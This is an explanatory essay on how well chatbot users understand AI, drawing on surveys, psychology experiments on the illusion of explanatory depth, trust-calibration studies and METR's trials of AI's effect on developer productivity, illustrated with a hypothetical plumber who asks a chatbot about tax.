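But developers' scepticism about AI is a safeguard only if it leads them to check its work. @IT's *AIコーディングが日常化、だが「コードを信頼できない」「検証もやり切れない」* (2026) reports a survey by the software company Sonar of more than 1,100 developers who had used AI at work. Although 96% did not fully trust AI-generated code to work correctly, only 48% always checked it before adding it to a project, so at least 48% neither fully trusted the code nor always checked it. Sonar sells tools for checking code, so it has an interest in such findings, and few careful developers would "fully trust" a colleague's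 code either. Still, 58% of the developers said they used AI on services critical to their organisations.

### What people think a chatbot does

Most chatbot users think they know how to use one. In Pew Research Center's *What do Americans think AI is?* (2026), 18% of adults were extremely or very confident in their ability to use a chatbot, and another 22% were somewhat confident. Together, they make up about four in five of the 49% of adults who use chatbots. Pew did not test how well they could use one.

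In August 2025, the Searchlight Institute, a think tank, and the polling firm Tavern Research tested 2,301 US adults' knowledge of AI with multiple-choice questions, then published the data. *How do people think AI works?* (Mishra, 2026) analysed the answers. Most people knew what chatbots are for, with 86% choosing writing text and answering questions.

They did much worse on how a chatbot answers questions. Only 28% chose the correct answer, that it guesses what words should come next based on learned patterns. The most popular answer, chosen by 45%, was that it looks up the exact answer in a database. Another 21% thought it followed a script of prewritten responses, and 6% thought a human in the background wrote the answers.

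With four options, people who picked at random would have been right 25% of the time. Few people can have answered entirely at random, because more would then have chosen the human in the background. But some of the 28% who answered correctly were presumably guessing, so the share who knew the answer was probably smaller.

Regular chatbot users did no better than everybody else. Of the regular users, 27% chose the correct answer, which was about predicting words, compared with 28% of all respondents. Another 44% of regular users chose the answer about a database. On this question, knowing that someone used chatbots regularly gave almost no information about whether they understood how chatbots work.

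The sample can't rule out a small difference in either direction. The margin of error was 3.2 percentage points for the whole survey, and would be nearly twice that for the roughly 30% of respondents who used chatbots at least sometimes. But if regular use required much understanding of how chatbots produce answers, the difference would have been far larger than these margins.

Frequent users did do better on the question of how AI systems learn to write. Overall, 39% correctly said the systems had read huge amounts of text, while 33% thought programmers had written down rules for writing. College graduates and the youngest adults were also more likely to be right. Frequent users may have learned this from their chatbots or the news, but young and educated people also use AI more, so frequent users might have known it anyway.

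### How good a test this is

The "correct" answer about predicting words is a simplification. It describes the form of a language model's task but little of what the model does internally to make a good estimate. It also leaves out post-training, after which the model no longer simply continues text in the most typical way. The word "guessing" may also have put off people who had seen a chatbot solve a hard problem.

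The belief that AI looks up answers in a database is less wrong than it used to be. Many chatbots now search the web, and a user who watches one search and then list the pages it found may well describe that as looking up the answer. The 23% of people who said that AI learned to write because people typed in answers to millions of questions were also partly right. Most of the training doesn't work that way, but people do write example answers for the later stages.

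Even so, the difference between looking up an answer and producing one matters in practice. If a chatbot retrieved exact answers from a database, the plumber should get the same answer about his van lease however he phrased the question, and no answer when the database had none. Instead, he got two contradictory answers, and a chatbot may give a fluent answer even when it has no good source. Mishra plausibly suggests that people who think chatbots retrieve answers from a database will trust them too much, but none of the results Mishra describes compares their trust with that of people who don't think this.

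Interviews suggest how such a belief could affect behaviour. For CNTI's *Where Information Comes From*, researchers watched weekly chatbot users in the United States and India share their screens and explain what they were doing. One user described chatbots as "nothing but a library". Most treated links as proof that an answer was accurate and seldom opened them. They assumed that the chatbot had read the pages and summarised them correctly. One said there was no need to check because "you can always double check if you want to".

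CNTI warns that its interviews can't show how common these habits are, but they do show how people act on their beliefs, which a multiple-choice question can't. Many users checked an answer only if it seemed wrong or if a lot depended on it. Well over half remembered getting inaccurate information but kept using chatbots, and few could describe a particular case.

The Searchlight survey's question about "hallucinations", the usual name for false statements that AI systems make up, mainly tests whether people know the word. Only 51% chose the right meaning. Mishra concludes that the other half of the public doesn't know that AI can make things up, but a user who has caught a chatbot inventing a court case may never have heard it called a hallucination. Users did slightly worse than non-users, at 49% and 52%, but the difference is too small to mean much.

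Someone could do well on all these questions without understanding much. A person can learn from a headline that chatbots predict words and still be unable to say why one gave last year's mileage rate. That person can repeat the claim but lacks one of the abilities on Hills's list, which is applying it to a changed case. To test for understanding, a survey would have to ask people to predict what a chatbot would do or to explain it in their own words.

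### Whether people who know more are keener to use AI

Tully and colleagues ran seven studies that compared people's knowledge of AI with their inclination to use it. People who knew less were generally more inclined to use it, contrary to what respondents had predicted in the team's opinion polls.

The researchers measured knowledge in three ways. For the comparison of countries, they used an index of AI talent based on job titles, programming activity and coursework. For the other studies, they gave people one of two multiple-choice tests. They wrote one test of 25 questions themselves, with advice from data scientists and programmers. For the other, they asked two AI systems to write questions on 17 skills that earlier researchers had identified as the basis of AI literacy. The measure of receptivity changed from study to study:

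| Study | Who took part | Measure of receptivity | Link with knowledge of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 countries | Agreement with four favourable statements about AI | Negative |
| 2 | 234 undergraduates | Willingness to use a chatbot for written assignments | Negative |
| 3 | 401 online workers | Reported use of five kinds of AI tool | Negative |
| 4 | 1,006 US adults | Preference for AI over a human on five tasks | Negative |
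| 5 | 1,000 online participants | The statements from Study 1, rated on a scale | Negative, but very weak |
| 6 | 1,099 online workers | Preference for AI over a human on 26 tasks | Negative, but weaker for objective tasks |
| 7 | 1,006 members of a consumer panel | Preference for AI over a human on ten tasks | Negative or positive, depending on the tasks |

The link between knowing less about AI and being more receptive to it is fairly consistent but not strong. In Study 4, people who got five more questions right scored, on average, about half a point lower on a seven-point scale of preference for AI. Across Studies 2 to 6, the published statistics imply that knowledge of AI accounted for only 0.5% to 10% of the variation in receptivity.

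Study 1 is the weakest evidence about individuals. A country may have many AI specialists and a public that knows little about AI. The link also shrank by about 40% when the researchers accounted for countries' levels of human development.

Tully and colleagues expected people who know less about AI to be more receptive to it because it seems magical to them. When a computer writes a love poem, somebody who doesn't know how it could do so without having feelings may be awed, as people are by a conjuring trick they can't explain. To test this, the researchers asked people how strongly they agreed with statements such as AI "seems like wizardry". People who knew less found AI more magical, and in Study 5 they also felt more awe. These feelings statistically accounted for part of the link between low knowledge and receptivity.

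In Study 5, people who knew less about AI thought it was less capable and were more afraid of what it would do to humanity. In a follow-up to Study 6, they also thought it was less ethical. They were more open to AI despite these opinions, so several of the more obvious explanations for their openness failed.

Study 7 tested the explanation more directly by changing the tasks. The researchers made ten pairs of tasks, each pair from the same field, with one task that seems to need distinctly human traits and one that doesn't. In news, for example, the first task was writing an opinionated editorial and the second was checking facts and sources. People who knew more about AI were less willing to give it the first kind of task but more willing to give it the second. Among people with five more correct answers, willingness was 0.6 points lower on the seven-point scale for the first kind and 0.4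 points higher for the second.

The plumber's tax questions are more like checking facts than writing an editorial. If Study 7's results apply here, people who understand AI may be somewhat keener than others to use it for such questions. His use would then be weak evidence that he knows something about AI. Using a chatbot to write love poems would be weak evidence that someone knows little about it. But the study measured whether people preferred AI or a human, and the plumber might use a chatbot because he can't afford a human adviser.

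### Other evidence on the same link

Inouzhe Valdes reanalysed data from Study 3, the only one of the seven studies to ask about past use of real products. The reanalysis confirmed the overall negative link, but this came mostly from tools such as image generators, website builders and meditation apps, which most participants had never tried. The estimated chance of having used such a tool was 50% for people far below the average score on the knowledge test and 18% for people far above it. Writing assistants were the exception, with a weak and uncertain link. So in this study, people who knew less seem to have tried a wider range of AI products without necessarily using chatbots more. This doesn't refute the explanation based on magic, but it casts doubt on whether that explanation covers everyday chatbot use.

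*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, found that people with practical experience of an AI application tend to view it more favourably. Some studies found that people with better computer skills considered algorithms fairer, but others found that these people saw more risks, perhaps because they knew more about how companies use personal data.

Careless answers could also explain part of the link. Someone who clicks through a survey without reading will fail the knowledge test and choose answers near the middle of the other scales. If attentive people strongly prefer a human for most of the tasks, the careless person will look keen on AI by comparison. Tully and colleagues used attention checks to guard against this. In Study 2, 42% of the students failed the check, and the link remained when the researchers excluded them.

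None of the seven studies changed how much people knew. Tully and colleagues warn that demystifying AI could make it less appealing, but they acknowledge that researchers still need to test whether teaching people about AI has this effect. A course might put some people off AI and help others find good uses for it.

### Noticing that there is an algorithm

Some people use an algorithm every day without knowing that it exists. In the mid-2010s, Facebook's News Feed showed users only some of their friends' posts, chosen by software. Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015), in *I always assumed that I wasn’t really that close to [her]*, interviewed 40 users in and around Champaign, Illinois, all but one of whom used Facebook at least once a day. The researchers asked them to imagine that a friend had posted a public story and to say whether it would appear in their feed. Answers to this and similar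 questions showed that 25 of the 40 (62.5%) did not know that Facebook left any posts out.

The sample was small and local, so the exact percentage is a poor estimate for Facebook users in general. But the study shows that a person can use a system daily without knowing a basic fact about it.

Some kinds of use were associated with awareness. The people who knew about the algorithm visited Facebook about 27 times a day on average, compared with seven times for the others. All seven people who managed a Facebook page or group knew, probably because Facebook showed them how many people each post had reached. The six who had never adjusted their feed's settings were all unaware. But people who had belonged to Facebook for longer or had more friends on it were no more likely to know. Eslami and colleagues concluded that people had to engage actively with the system to learn about it, and that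 exposure to its results was not enough. Since they only compared users, people who already knew about the algorithm may also have been more inclined to change the settings.

Most of those who knew about the filter had worked it out for themselves, often by noticing that they saw far more posts from some friends than from others. They could tell that posts were being filtered, but not how. One said, "there’s something going on, I just don’t know what it is exactly".

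The people who didn't know about the filter thought they had missed posts by scrolling too fast or visiting too rarely. When the researchers showed them the posts that Facebook had hidden, several were surprised that friends they thought never posted had been posting all along. One had assumed that a woman whose posts never appeared was not a close friend.

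## Experiments on how well people think they understand

Surveys can show that many people are wrong about how chatbots work, but not whether those people suspect they are wrong. If the plumber knows he can't explain how his chatbot works, he has a reason to be careful with unfamiliar questions. If he wrongly thinks he can, he may be too sure that he knows where it will fail. Psychologists have studied this kind of overconfidence for more than twenty years, mostly with everyday objects such as zippers, toilets and bicycles.

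### Rating, explaining and rating again

The illusion of explanatory depth is the tendency to believe that one can explain how something works until one tries. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil gave it that name in 2002 and tested for it with a procedure that many later researchers have copied. *Understanding, fast and shallow* and Wilson's *Strength and Persistence of the Illusion of Explanatory Depth* describe the steps:

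1. People learn to use a scale from 1 to 7 by studying examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding of a crossbow.
2. They rate how well they understand 48 things, such as a zipper or a can opener.
3. They write a step-by-step causal explanation of four of them and rate their understanding again.
4. They answer a question that requires knowing the mechanism, such as how pulling a pump's handle makes air enter the chamber.
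5. They read an expert's explanation and rate once more how well they had understood the thing.

In Cook's interview *You Do Not Think Alone*, the psychologist Steven Sloman recalls that people initially rated their understanding near the middle of the scale on average. Their ratings fell after they tried to explain what they had rated. But people are not overconfident about everything they know. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz (2011) note in *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing* that ratings did not fall for procedures, such as cooking pasta, and fell much less for facts and for stories, such as the plots of films.

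*I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) summarises two possible reasons for the difference. The first is that people can easily tell whether they have named a capital city or finished a recipe, but find it hard to say what a complete explanation would contain. The second is that they often recall facts and follow procedures, but rarely have to explain a mechanism.

Getting a good answer from a chatbot is a procedure, so if the plumber says he knows how to do it, he is probably about right. He is more likely to be mistaken if he says he knows how the chatbot works.

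Mills and Keil (2004), in *Knowing the limits of one's understanding*, found the illusion in young schoolchildren, again for devices but not for procedures. Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024), in *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees*, found it for devices in three studies with 607 participants in total.

Some of the fall could be a statistical artefact. Wilson notes that a person who gives an extreme rating by accident will probably give a less extreme one next time. But such accidents should make some first ratings too low and others too high, so on their own they would not lower the average unless the researchers had chosen things that people had rated highly.

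*Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers and colleagues, 2023) found that after people tried to explain how a zipper works, they also reported knowing less about how snow forms. This result is harder to fit into the usual account, in which explaining a thing exposes gaps in what one knows about it. Trying to explain anything may make people more modest in general, or stricter about what counts as understanding. A fall in ratings is therefore a poor measure of how much people know. Measuring that requires a test with right and wrong answers.

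### Cyclists and bicycles

In *The science of cycology* (2006), Lawson gave people an incomplete sketch of a bicycle and asked them to add the pedals, the chain and the missing parts of the frame. She then asked them to pick the correct version of each from four pictures, in case they were bad at drawing. She counted only errors that would have stopped the bicycle from working properly. The most common error in the drawings was a chain around both wheels, which would have to stretch whenever the rider turned the handlebars.

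| Group | Number of people | At least one error in the drawing | At least one error with the pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-experts | 81 | 44% | 40% |
| Non-experts told to think about how a bicycle works | 94 | 60% | 55% |
| Non-experts with a real bicycle in view | 58 | 16% | 12% |
| Cycling experts | 68 | 9% | 13% |

About 80% of the people in the first two groups rarely or never cycled, although almost all of them had learned to. Among the experts, 88% cycled at least once a week. At first sight, regular use goes with understanding, at least for bicycles.

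But the experts were enthusiasts, and Lawson tested many of them at a cycling campaign's annual meeting. The exceptions in each group suggest that frequent riding did not explain the experts' better results. The 30 people in the first two groups who cycled at least once a month did about as badly as the rest of those groups. The seven experts who cycled less than once a week did about as well as the other experts. One woman who cycled on most days drew a bicycle with a frame that made steering impossible and a chain around both wheels.

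Repairing bicycles may help people understand them more than riding does. Men without expertise rode much less than the expert women, but had about as much experience of repairs and made about as many errors. This is weak evidence, because there were only 18 expert women, and Lawson suggested that men might also understand mechanical objects better for other reasons. But the study of Facebook's News Feed found something similar: people who managed pages knew about the filter, while long membership made no difference. A cyclist with a broken chain has to look at where it goes, whereas the plumber can't look inside his chatbot and usually responds to a bad answer by asking again.

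Drawing an impossible bicycle barely lowered people's confidence. The first group rated their knowledge of how bicycles work at 4.6 out of 7 before the test and 4.5 after it, and the second group's rating fell from 4.2 to 4.0. People who rated themselves higher made fewer errors, but the link was modest.

Lawson also gives an example from her own diving. She had carried lead weight belts for years and knew that she only just floated in her dry suit when she wore her own belt. One night she went into the water with three belts and sank to the bottom of the harbour. She understood why immediately afterwards, but her years of experience had not led her to predict what would happen when the situation changed slightly.

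### Why people overrate their understanding

One cause is that people confuse knowing how to use a thing with knowing how it works. Zemla and Corral (2024), in *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, asked 329 students to rate how well they understood the workings of 41 devices. Half the students saw an ordinary photograph of each device, and their average rating was 5.37 out of 7. The others saw its parts, such as a car with the bonnet open or a stapler in six pieces, and their average was 4.22. This second group gave lower ratings for 40 of the 41 devices.

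The photographs might have lowered the ratings simply because they showed parts that the students didn't recognise, so Zemla and Corral ran a second experiment without pictures. Some students answered unrelated true-or-false questions about mechanisms, such as how scars heal, before rating how well they understood the devices. Their ratings averaged 4.84, compared with 5.10 for students whose questions were about what things are for and 5.11 for students who had no questions. The difference is small, and the questions about mechanisms may have been more discouraging because they were harder. But the result suggests that when nothing reminds people of the mechanism, they tend to rate their functional understanding instead.

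Silk-Eglit and Kurtz found something similar with the original procedure. When they asked students to rate how well they understood the physical workings of a zipper and a pump, rather than the objects in general, ratings later fell less for the zipper and no longer fell for the pump. Confusion about the question can't be the whole explanation, though, because Rozenblit and Keil also found the illusion for natural phenomena such as tides, which nobody operates.

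If the same confusion applies to AI, a survey that asks people how well they understand it will partly measure how well they can use it. The plumber could honestly rate his understanding five out of seven because he gets good answers from AI about his van.

Familiarity has a similar effect. People recognise a common object so easily that they think they know it in detail, but they often remember it badly. Zemla and Corral describe an experiment in which fewer than half of participants could pick out the real US penny from fifteen drawings.

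Visible parts also make people more confident that they understand a device. Rozenblit and Keil found that people gave higher first ratings to devices whose parts were mostly visible. Someone looking at a bicycle can work out what the chain does, and may assume they already knew. Lawson's non-experts made few errors with a real bicycle in view, so they could evidently follow the mechanism when they saw it but had not remembered it.

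Chatbot users should be less prone to this mistake than cyclists, because a chatbot has no visible parts. But some chatbots display their reasoning, and users could think this shows them how the chatbot works.

People may also mistake knowing the name of a part for knowing what it does. Chromik and colleagues describe this as another of the causes Rozenblit and Keil proposed. A complicated system has parts within parts, and someone who can name the largest ones may not notice how little they know about the levels below. A chatbot user who has heard of neural networks, training data and tokens could easily make this mistake. Knowing those words would not help the plumber explain why his chatbot changed its answer about the van lease.

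### Other people's knowledge

People also seem to count what others know as partly their own. In 2016 Sloman and Nathaniel Rabb tested this in *Your Understanding Is My Understanding* by inventing natural phenomena, such as a new kind of glowing rock, and describing them without explanation. They told some participants that scientists understood the phenomenon and others that scientists did not, then asked participants how well they understood it themselves.

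Brown University's *Believing that others understand helps us feel that we do* (2016) describes a first experiment in which 69 participants rated their own understanding of how a rock glowed. The average rating was 2.42 out of 7 among those told that scientists understood it and 1.79 among those told that scientists did not. Neither group had learned anything about how the rock glowed, so the difference could not come from actual understanding.

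In the second experiment, some participants read that scientists understood the phenomenon but had to keep their knowledge secret. Their average was 1.77, compared with 1.93 when the scientists could share what they knew and 1.63 when the scientists did not understand the phenomenon. The scientists' knowledge seems to have increased people's sense of understanding only when they could, at least in principle, access it.

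The participants might have been embarrassed to admit that they did not understand something that others did, or they might have been rating how easy the phenomenon was to understand. In the third experiment, Sloman and Rabb therefore described some phenomena as easy and others as hard, and the effect was the same for both. In the last experiment, they reminded people that a description is not an explanation. The effect remained but was smaller, at 2.10 against 1.90. Fullerton, Sloman and Chan, in *Evidence for a Community of Knowledge Across Culture*, later found the same pattern in China.

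All these ratings are near the bottom of the scale, and they differ by 0.2 to 0.6 points. Most people realised that they did not understand the glowing rock. Borrowed knowledge alone is therefore unlikely to explain why people rated their understanding of a zipper near the middle of the scale.

The experiments are still relevant to AI, because many people seem to assume that somebody understands it. If the plumber wrongly infers from a chatbot's popularity that its engineers can explain it, he may also come to feel, mistakenly, that he understands it slightly better himself. This is a guess, because Sloman and Rabb did not test beliefs about technology. The result with secret knowledge suggests that the effect might be weaker for people who know how little AI companies publish about their newest models.

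Access to information can have a similar effect even without an expert. Wilson cites Fisher, Goddu and Keil's 2015 research on internet search as evidence that people think they know more about something when they believe they can easily look it up. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* makes the plausible but unconfirmed prediction that being able to ask an AI could inflate people's sense of what they know in the same way, and that this will get worse as answers become easier to get.

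Relying on other people's knowledge is usually sensible. Keil (2010), in *The Feasibility of Folk Science*, describes lay explanations as coarse and full of gaps, but adds that scientists' explanations may not be so different, and science works anyway. Being unable to explain a zipper does a person little harm, because somebody else can make and repair zippers. The illusion of understanding does more harm when there is nobody to ask, or when it stops people from asking.

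### Three things a chatbot user could overrate

After a year of asking about tax, the plumber might overrate how well he understands the chatbot, how well he understands tax, or how accurate his tax return is. He could be right about any one of these and wrong about the others. A tax inspector who uses a chatbot may understand the rule on van leases and know nothing about neural networks. An engineer who trained the model may understand neural networks but not the rule. Somebody who understands neither could still judge correctly that about one in ten of the answers on his tax return is wrong.

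What each experiment shows therefore depends on what people were judging. When people overestimate their scores on a test they took with ChatGPT's help, for instance, they misjudge their own performance, which doesn't show what they believe about how ChatGPT works.

Chatbots make these things easier to confuse because they also answer questions about themselves. If the plumber asks how the chatbot reached its answer about tax, it gives him what looks like an explanation of how it works. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) warns that such explanations often don't match the process that produced the answer, and that even developers find it very hard to check whether they do. A user who believed them could become more confident that he understands the chatbot without learning anything about how it works.

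### Explanations of an AI model

Chromik and colleagues tested whether people overrate their understanding of an AI model after seeing genuine explanations of its predictions. Participants played private lenders on an imaginary loan website. The model estimated the chance that each applicant would miss a repayment, using seven facts such as credit history and number of dependants. It combined by vote the predictions of 100 decision trees, each a branching series of simple questions. That is too many trees for a person to keep track of, though a person can read any one of them.

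To explain a prediction, the researchers used a standard method that divides it among the facts about the applicant:

estimated risk = 32% + the contributions of the seven facts

The 32% is the share of loans in the data that went wrong. For one applicant, having three or more dependants lowered the estimate by seven percentage points. The website coloured facts that raised the risk red and facts that lowered it blue. People could look at 16 applicants at a time, load more, and invent their own to see what the model predicted.

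Each explanation is exact for one applicant but may not apply to the next, because the facts interact. The same number of dependants can matter a lot for one applicant and hardly at all for another. To understand the whole model, participants had to work out these interactions from the examples.

Forty people from a university did the experiment with a researcher supervising by video. Another 107, all with degrees, did it online by themselves. Both groups rated their understanding repeatedly on a scale from 1 to 7:

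| When they rated their understanding | 40 supervised participants | 107 online participants |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions without explanations | Not asked | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing down how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After trying to predict what the model would do | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing how well they had predicted | 3.73 | 3.64 |

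The total fall after participants explored the explanations was about 0.9 points in the supervised group and 1.1 points online. On the prediction test, the supervised group averaged 2.85 correct answers out of eight and the online group 2.66. Guessing would have produced about 1.9, so people had learned only a little about the model.

Writing an explanation made the supervised group noticeably less confident in their understanding, as in Rozenblit and Keil's experiments, but it had little effect on the online group. The online participants had spent less than half as long exploring the explanations and had written their own more quickly. They lost confidence only when they saw their scores. An illusion of understanding that disappears when people try hard to explain something may therefore persist in everyday use, where nobody asks them to explain it.

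Six of the supervised participants thought aloud, which showed how the mistakes arose. One decided that the prediction depended only on credit history, then loaded more applicants and found an exception. Others noticed an effect they didn't expect and called the model illogical. The plumber probably forms rules about his chatbot in much the same way, but he sees far fewer of the exceptions, because nobody marks its answers right or wrong.

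The online participants already rated their understanding at 4.33 after at most a few minutes with a table of unexplained predictions, and the explanations added only 0.4 points, so the experiment doesn't show that the explanations created the illusion. Some of the final fall in ratings may also be disappointment at a low score, which is a judgement of performance as much as of understanding. And a loan model with seven inputs is far simpler than a chatbot, so people might be either more or less confident that they understand a chatbot.

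### Explanations from a chatbot

A more recent experiment, *Overconfidence without Understanding*, concerns what people learn from a chatbot about other subjects. The researchers gave 102 university students four questions and asked them to predict how well they could explain the answers. One group first asked a custom version of ChatGPT, which gave them texts the researchers had checked in advance. Another group received the same texts directly, and a third received nothing. All the students then wrote their explanations and rated them.

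The gap between the students' predictions and their later ratings was largest in the group that used the chatbot. These students also wrote less accurate explanations than those who read the same texts without it. Since the texts were identical, errors in the chatbot's answers can't explain why this group did worse. Perhaps asking a question and getting an immediate reply felt like understanding, so the students read less carefully. If the groups were equal, each had about 34 students, so the result needs repeating with more people.

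If the finding holds up, the plumber may overestimate how well he understands tax more after asking a chatbot than after reading the same words in a leaflet. But the students never had to explain ChatGPT, so the experiment is not evidence of how well they understood it.

### Whether months of use would help

None of these experiments followed people through months of using a chatbot to see whether they got better at explaining how it works. Lawson compared frequent and infrequent cyclists but did not change how much anybody cycled, and Chromik's participants spent only minutes with their model. In the Searchlight survey, regular chatbot users were no better than everybody else at saying how chatbots produce answers, but respondents answered only one multiple-choice question about this, on one occasion.

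A direct test would start with people who have hardly used chatbots and assign half of them at random to use one every day for several months. Before and after, everyone would rate their understanding, explain in their own words how a chatbot produces an answer, and predict what it would do with unfamiliar questions. If the daily users' ratings rose but their explanations and predictions did not improve, daily use would have raised their confidence without improving their understanding. The researchers would also have to use the same version of the chatbot throughout, since a user who had learned how the old version behaved might fail the test on a new one.

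## Experiments on what users learn from experience with AI

A plumber who asks a chatbot about tax for a year may not learn how it works, but he could still learn when to believe it. In experiments, people sometimes learn to tell an AI system's good answers from its bad ones, and whether they do depends a lot on whether they find out which answers were wrong.

### Why following good advice is not enough

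Suppose an AI system answers 100 questions, 80 of them correctly, and a user acts on 95 of the answers:

| | The user follows the answer | The user rejects the answer |
|---|---|---|
| The AI is right (80 answers) | 76 | 4 (under-reliance) |
| The AI is wrong (20 answers) | 19 (over-reliance) | 1 |

This user follows nearly all the good advice, which looks like well-judged trust in a system that is usually right. But the user also follows nearly all the bad advice. Of the 95 answers acted on, 76 are right, which is 80%, and picking 95 answers at random would do just as well. A simple measure of whether someone can tell the answers apart is

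discrimination = share of right answers followed − share of wrong answers followed

A user who follows 95% of the AI's right answers and 95% of its wrong ones scores zero on a measure that subtracts the second rate from the first. A second user who follows 72 of the 80 right answers and eight of the 20 wrong ones scores 90% − 40%, or 50 percentage points, and 90% of the answers this user acts on are right. An employer who counted only how often staff accept the AI's suggestions would rate the first user higher.

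The table still leaves out what the user would have done alone. If the plumber already thought his van lease was deductible, he hasn't necessarily relied on the chatbot when it agrees. Some researchers therefore ask people for their own answer first. Over-reliance then means giving up a right answer for the AI's wrong one, and under-reliance means keeping a wrong answer when the AI's is right.

Other researchers ask people to rate their trust from 0 to 100 and compare the ratings with how often the system was right. By this measure, someone who rates every answer 80 is perfectly calibrated on average to a system that is right 80% of the time, even though they can't tell which answers to reject.

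### Fifteen cases without a diagnosis

*Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* reports an experiment from October 2025 that compared what people learn from an introduction to an AI system with what they learn from seeing it work. The participants were 418 UK adults, and the system looked for skin cancer in magnified photographs of skin lesions.

Each participant saw 15 photographs. Each photograph came with the system's score for how likely the lesion was to be melanoma, a score for how familiar that kind of image was to the system, and a map of the areas that had most influenced the system. Participants then rated how much they trusted the prediction, how trustworthy it was, and how accurate it was likely to be. The 10% of participants who best estimated the system's accuracy earned a £1.50 bonus, which gave participants a reason to pay attention without rewarding them for trusting the system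 more or less.

The researchers randomly gave each participant one of five introductions. One had no examples, one had examples of confident predictions, one had examples of unconfident predictions, and one had an example of each. The fifth also had an example of each, along with a warning that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the prediction. Each participant also received one of five sets of cases, which differed in the mix of right and wrong predictions the system made.

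Calibration was the distance between a participant's judgements and the system's performance. The researchers calculated it against six benchmarks, such as the share of correct predictions, and these are the averages:

| Judgement | Variation in calibration explained by the set of cases | Further variation explained by the introduction |
|---|---|---|
| General questionnaire about trust | 12.4% | 1.5% |
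| Trust, rated case by case | 30.6% | 3.2% |
| Accuracy, estimated case by case | 33.1% | 3.1% |

The cases people saw seem to have affected their calibration far more than what the researchers told them beforehand. But some of this difference probably comes from how calibration is calculated. If everyone rated the system at 70 out of 100, people who saw it get 70% of cases right would look well calibrated and people who saw it get half right would look badly calibrated, even if nobody had noticed how often it was right.

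The case-by-case ratings are a cleaner test. The set of cases participants saw explained between 6% and 7% of the variation in these ratings, and the introduction they had read explained about 5% more. Participants responded to the cases, but perhaps not much more than to the introduction.

Of the introductions, only the warning had a fairly consistent effect, and only on the case-by-case judgements. Compared with the introduction that had no examples, it detectably changed the calibration of trust on three of the six benchmarks and of estimated accuracy on four. The researchers took this as partial support for their prediction that disclosing limitations works best. People who read the warning also rated their trust higher, at 73 out of 100 rather than 67, so it did not simply make them suspicious.

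The researchers had also predicted that calibration would improve over the 15 cases, but they found no evidence that it did. Their statistical models of calibration over time did not give reliable results, so the researchers could have missed a small improvement.

It is not surprising that people did not improve much, because nobody told them the true diagnoses. They could learn how the scores and maps varied, but not which predictions were wrong. They also saw only fifteen cases in about half an hour, whereas someone who used the system for months might hear from a doctor that it had missed something. Still, the experiment shows that people can look at an AI system's answers carefully, and be paid to do so, without learning how good the answers are.

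### Programmers who misjudged their own speed

Programmers get much better feedback, because they can run the code. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested what they learn from this feedback in a trial in early 2025. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes how 16 developers completed 246 real tasks on large software projects that they had worked on for an average of five years. Each task was randomly assigned, with equal odds, to allow or forbid AI. When allowed to use AI, most developers used Cursor, an AI code editor, with versions of Anthropic's Claude that were then among the best available.

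Before starting, the developers predicted that AI would cut the time they needed by 24%. Afterwards, they estimated that it had saved them 20%, but the tasks actually took 19% longer when they could use AI. Specialists in economics and machine learning who read a description of the trial predicted even larger savings, of 39% and 38% respectively.

The developers' forecasts of how long each task would take correlated fairly well with how long it took, at about 0.6 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Their error was specifically about how much difference AI made.

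The developers also took care with the AI's code. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and three quarters of them said they read every line. So they had prompt feedback on the code's quality, and they used it. But nobody did the same task both with and without AI, so they never saw how much time it had saved or lost them. Some also said that working with AI took less effort, which could easily have made the work seem faster than it was.

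Becker and colleagues found no clear improvement in developers' speed over their first 30 to 50 hours with Cursor. Developers with more than 50 hours seemed to work faster with it, but there was too little data to be sure. After the trial, 69% of the developers kept using Cursor. Becker and colleagues doubt that this was only because the developers had misjudged their speed, since the tool may have had other benefits. Their continued use is evidence that they valued Cursor, but not that it made them faster.

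The slowdown estimate is now out of date. METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. Becker, Rush and colleagues estimate in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) that AI cut the time tasks took by 18% for the returning developers and by 4% for the new ones. Both estimates are very uncertain, ranging from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones.

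Becker and colleagues call these figures unreliable and think the true saving was probably larger. The developers' reliance on AI had made its benefit hard to measure. Many no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, and METR was now paying $50 an hour instead of $150. Between 30% and 50% of the participants said they held back some tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI. One avoided tasks they expected to take two hours with AI and 20 without it. If those expectations were right, the trial missed the tasks on which AI helped most.

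METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The typical respondent thought AI made their work three times as fast and between 1.4 and 2 times as valuable, depending on how the question was worded. Speed can increase more than value because people start doing things that AI has made quick, such as building an interactive chart of their data, even if those things matter little.

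Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the questions about value. METR could check public results from only two of them, and judged that both had overstated their gains. METR's own employees gave the lowest estimates of any group. They knew about the first trial, so they may have corrected for the usual exaggeration, or overcorrected. METR leans weakly towards the first explanation. If so, learning about a controlled experiment corrected an exaggeration that their own experience had not.

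According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic staff who used the company's best unreleased model made even larger claims in October 2026, reporting that it made them about 12 times as productive on average. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because people gave them with little thought in informal polls.

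METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic and concluded that its models were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. This doesn't refute the figure of 12, because a company doesn't necessarily move 12 times as fast when each employee does. For example, everyone may still be waiting for the same chips. The public also has to take some of METR's conclusion on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

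AI now speeds up at least some technical work a great deal, but the people doing the work still can't reliably say by how much. METR's first trial remains the clearest measurement of the gap between people's estimates and AI's actual effect on their speed, and nobody has repeated it cleanly with current tools.

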